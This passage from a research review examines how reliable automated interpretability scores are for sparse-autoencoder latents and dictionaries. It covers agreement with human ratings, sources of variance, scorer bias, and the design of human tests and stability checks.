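When scores correlate with human ratings at 0.50, a researcher who keeps the 100 highest-scoring latents out of 1,000 misses 68 of the 100 that people rate highest. Most of the kept latents are still better than average, so the score is useful for avoiding bad latents but poor at finding the best ones. A shortlist of the 300 highest-scoring latents would contain about 65 of people's top 100 at a correlation of 0.50, and about 94 at 0.84. People could then read the shortlist and make the final choice.

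These figures may be too optimistic for the top of a ranking. A third of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's test had human scores above 80 percent, so which latents people rank in the top tenth depends partly on luck. A correlation can also come mostly from scores separating bad latents from decent ones. In Huang and colleagues' audit, GPT-4's scores carried no useful information about faithfulness once they were above 0.8.

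Puri and colleagues found something similar with Choi and colleagues' explanations for Llama 3.1 8B neurons. They compared the top tenth of explanations by simulation score with a random sample. The top tenth did only slightly better on two of their other measures: whether text written from the explanation activates the neuron, and whether natural text with strong activations contains the concept. It did worse on purity. All of these measures come from language models, so the result isn't evidence about human preferences, but it shows that selecting the top tenth by score may bring little improvement in qualities the score doesn't measure directly.

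### Comparing averages of whole dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues use automated scores to compare dictionaries, so unstable scores for single latents matter less to them. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unreliable too. They estimated how much of the variance in scores came from corpus, draw, explainer, paraphrase and dictionary design. Design accounted for 3 percent or less in every case except detection on Apertus, where the main text gives 11 percent and the appendix gives 15. Corpus or draw was usually the largest source of variance.

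A small share of variance doesn't make two designs indistinguishable, because averaging removes most of the variation between latents. These are the average scores for the three designs the researchers compared, with everything else held fixed. (A Matryoshka dictionary contains smaller dictionaries nested inside it.)

| Design | Pythia, simulation | Pythia, detection | Apertus, simulation | Apertus, detection |
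|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.508 | 0.700 |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.619 |
| Standard | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.618 |

With about 250 latents per design, the gap of 0.154 in simulation score between the standard and Matryoshka dictionaries on Pythia is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which latents were chosen. The harder problem is that simulation and detection rank the designs differently. Matryoshka on Pythia and BatchTopK on Apertus each rank last by simulation but first by detection.

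The Apertus figures may not reflect the dictionary designs at all. In the explainer experiment, the BatchTopK dictionary for Apertus averaged 0.672 on simulation and 0.617 on detection, with Gemini Flash as both explainer and scorer. These scores almost exactly match Matryoshka's in the table and are far from BatchTopK's. The two experiments sampled different latents, but that is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.083 between the two BatchTopK detection scores. An unreported difference in procedure seems more likely, which supports the researchers' concern better than the variance shares do.

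A change in the pipeline alters a comparison only if it affects one dictionary more than another. If new passages lower every dictionary's average by 0.2, the ranking stays the same. Two papers that used different passages could still reach opposite conclusions, because each would have measured only one of the dictionaries with the harder set. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the designs under a single set of conditions, and their variance model has no term for a design that does better with some passages than with others. Their results are therefore a good reason not to compare averages from different papers, but weaker evidence against comparisons within one paper.

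A scorer's own bias can also affect dictionaries unequally. Suppose dictionary A is truly better than dictionary B by 0.02, but the scorer underrates latents that depend on context by 0.10. If such latents make up half of A and a fifth of B, the bias lowers A's average by 0.05 and B's by 0.02. The expected result is then a lead of 0.01 for B. With a standard deviation of 0.16 among latents, the chance of ranking A first is:

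| Latents scored per dictionary | Standard error of the difference | Chance A is first, no bias | Chance A is first, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 | 81% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 99.7% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Repeating the whole measurement with new draws wouldn't reveal the bias, since with enough latents B would win every time.

### What a test on dictionaries would need

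Studies by Anthropic and Google DeepMind had people and models judge the same kinds of dictionary, but the human samples were too small to check close rankings. A better test would need people to judge enough latents from enough dictionaries to make the human averages reliable.

The intruder test suits this well because it doesn't depend on an explanation. To estimate a dictionary's average score, asking people one question about each of many latents is much more efficient than asking many questions about a few. Given the spread of human scores in Paulo and Belrose's test, 370 latents with one answer each give about the same standard error (0.025) as 100 latents with 15 answers each, with a quarter as many answers. If the dictionaries' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.04, the human averages would have a reliability of about 0.72, and a perfect automated score would correlate with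 them at about 0.85.

The number of dictionaries matters as much as the number of latents. An observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95 with ten dictionaries and 0.55 to 0.92 with twenty. Collecting 370 answers for each of twenty dictionaries would mean about 7,400 answers, which would take about 120 hours at a minute each. The dictionaries should include some with closely matched designs, because these are a harder test.

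Researchers could use the same answers to check for a bias toward one kind of latent. If the model answers items for the same latents, and 30 percent of those latents depend on context, they could pool the data to estimate how much more the model underrates context-dependent latents than the rest. The margin of error would be about 0.02, small enough to easily detect the bias of 0.10 in the example. Researchers could sort the latents beforehand with a count of the tokens that activate them, similar to the entropy measure that Heap and colleagues used.

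The ranking should also stay the same when the measurement is repeated. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ranked four variants of a dictionary under three random seeds and averaged the Spearman correlations between the rankings. The four core measures of reconstruction gave the same order under every seed (a correlation of 1.0), but some other measures produced no detectable consistent ranking. Four variants are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, though the difference between these measures is large. Automated interpretability scores could be checked the same way, with new passages instead of new seeds. Karvonen and colleagues require SAEBench's measures to be deterministic, which lets others reproduce a score exactly but doesn't show how much it would change with a different sample.

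Van der Ben and colleagues propose a cheaper stability check for researchers who have no human data. It has three steps:

1. Choose one factor to vary, by default the random draw of examples, and run the evaluation several times with everything else fixed.
2. Compute the ICC across runs. A value below 0.5 means that the scores of single latents are unreliable.
3. Compute the lift of the top-k lists. A value below 2 means that the choice of top latents is close to random.

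They say that passing is a minimum condition and doesn't guarantee validity. The thresholds are also lenient for picking out particular latents. With 250 latents, two top-ten lists reach a lift of 2 if they share 0.8 of a latent on average. If two runs correlate at 0.5, their top tenths share about 32 percent of their latents. The check measures the wrong thing for comparing dictionaries, because averages can be stable even when the ICC is low. Reporting how the difference between two dictionaries changes from draw to draw would be more useful.

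Their reporting checklist asks for five things:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how they were chosen |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model and version |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both |

The list should also include the scorer, which the study never varied, and the choice of non-activating passages, which can determine whether a test detects explanations that are too broad. It should also include the number of test passages per latent and any human judgments of the same latents.
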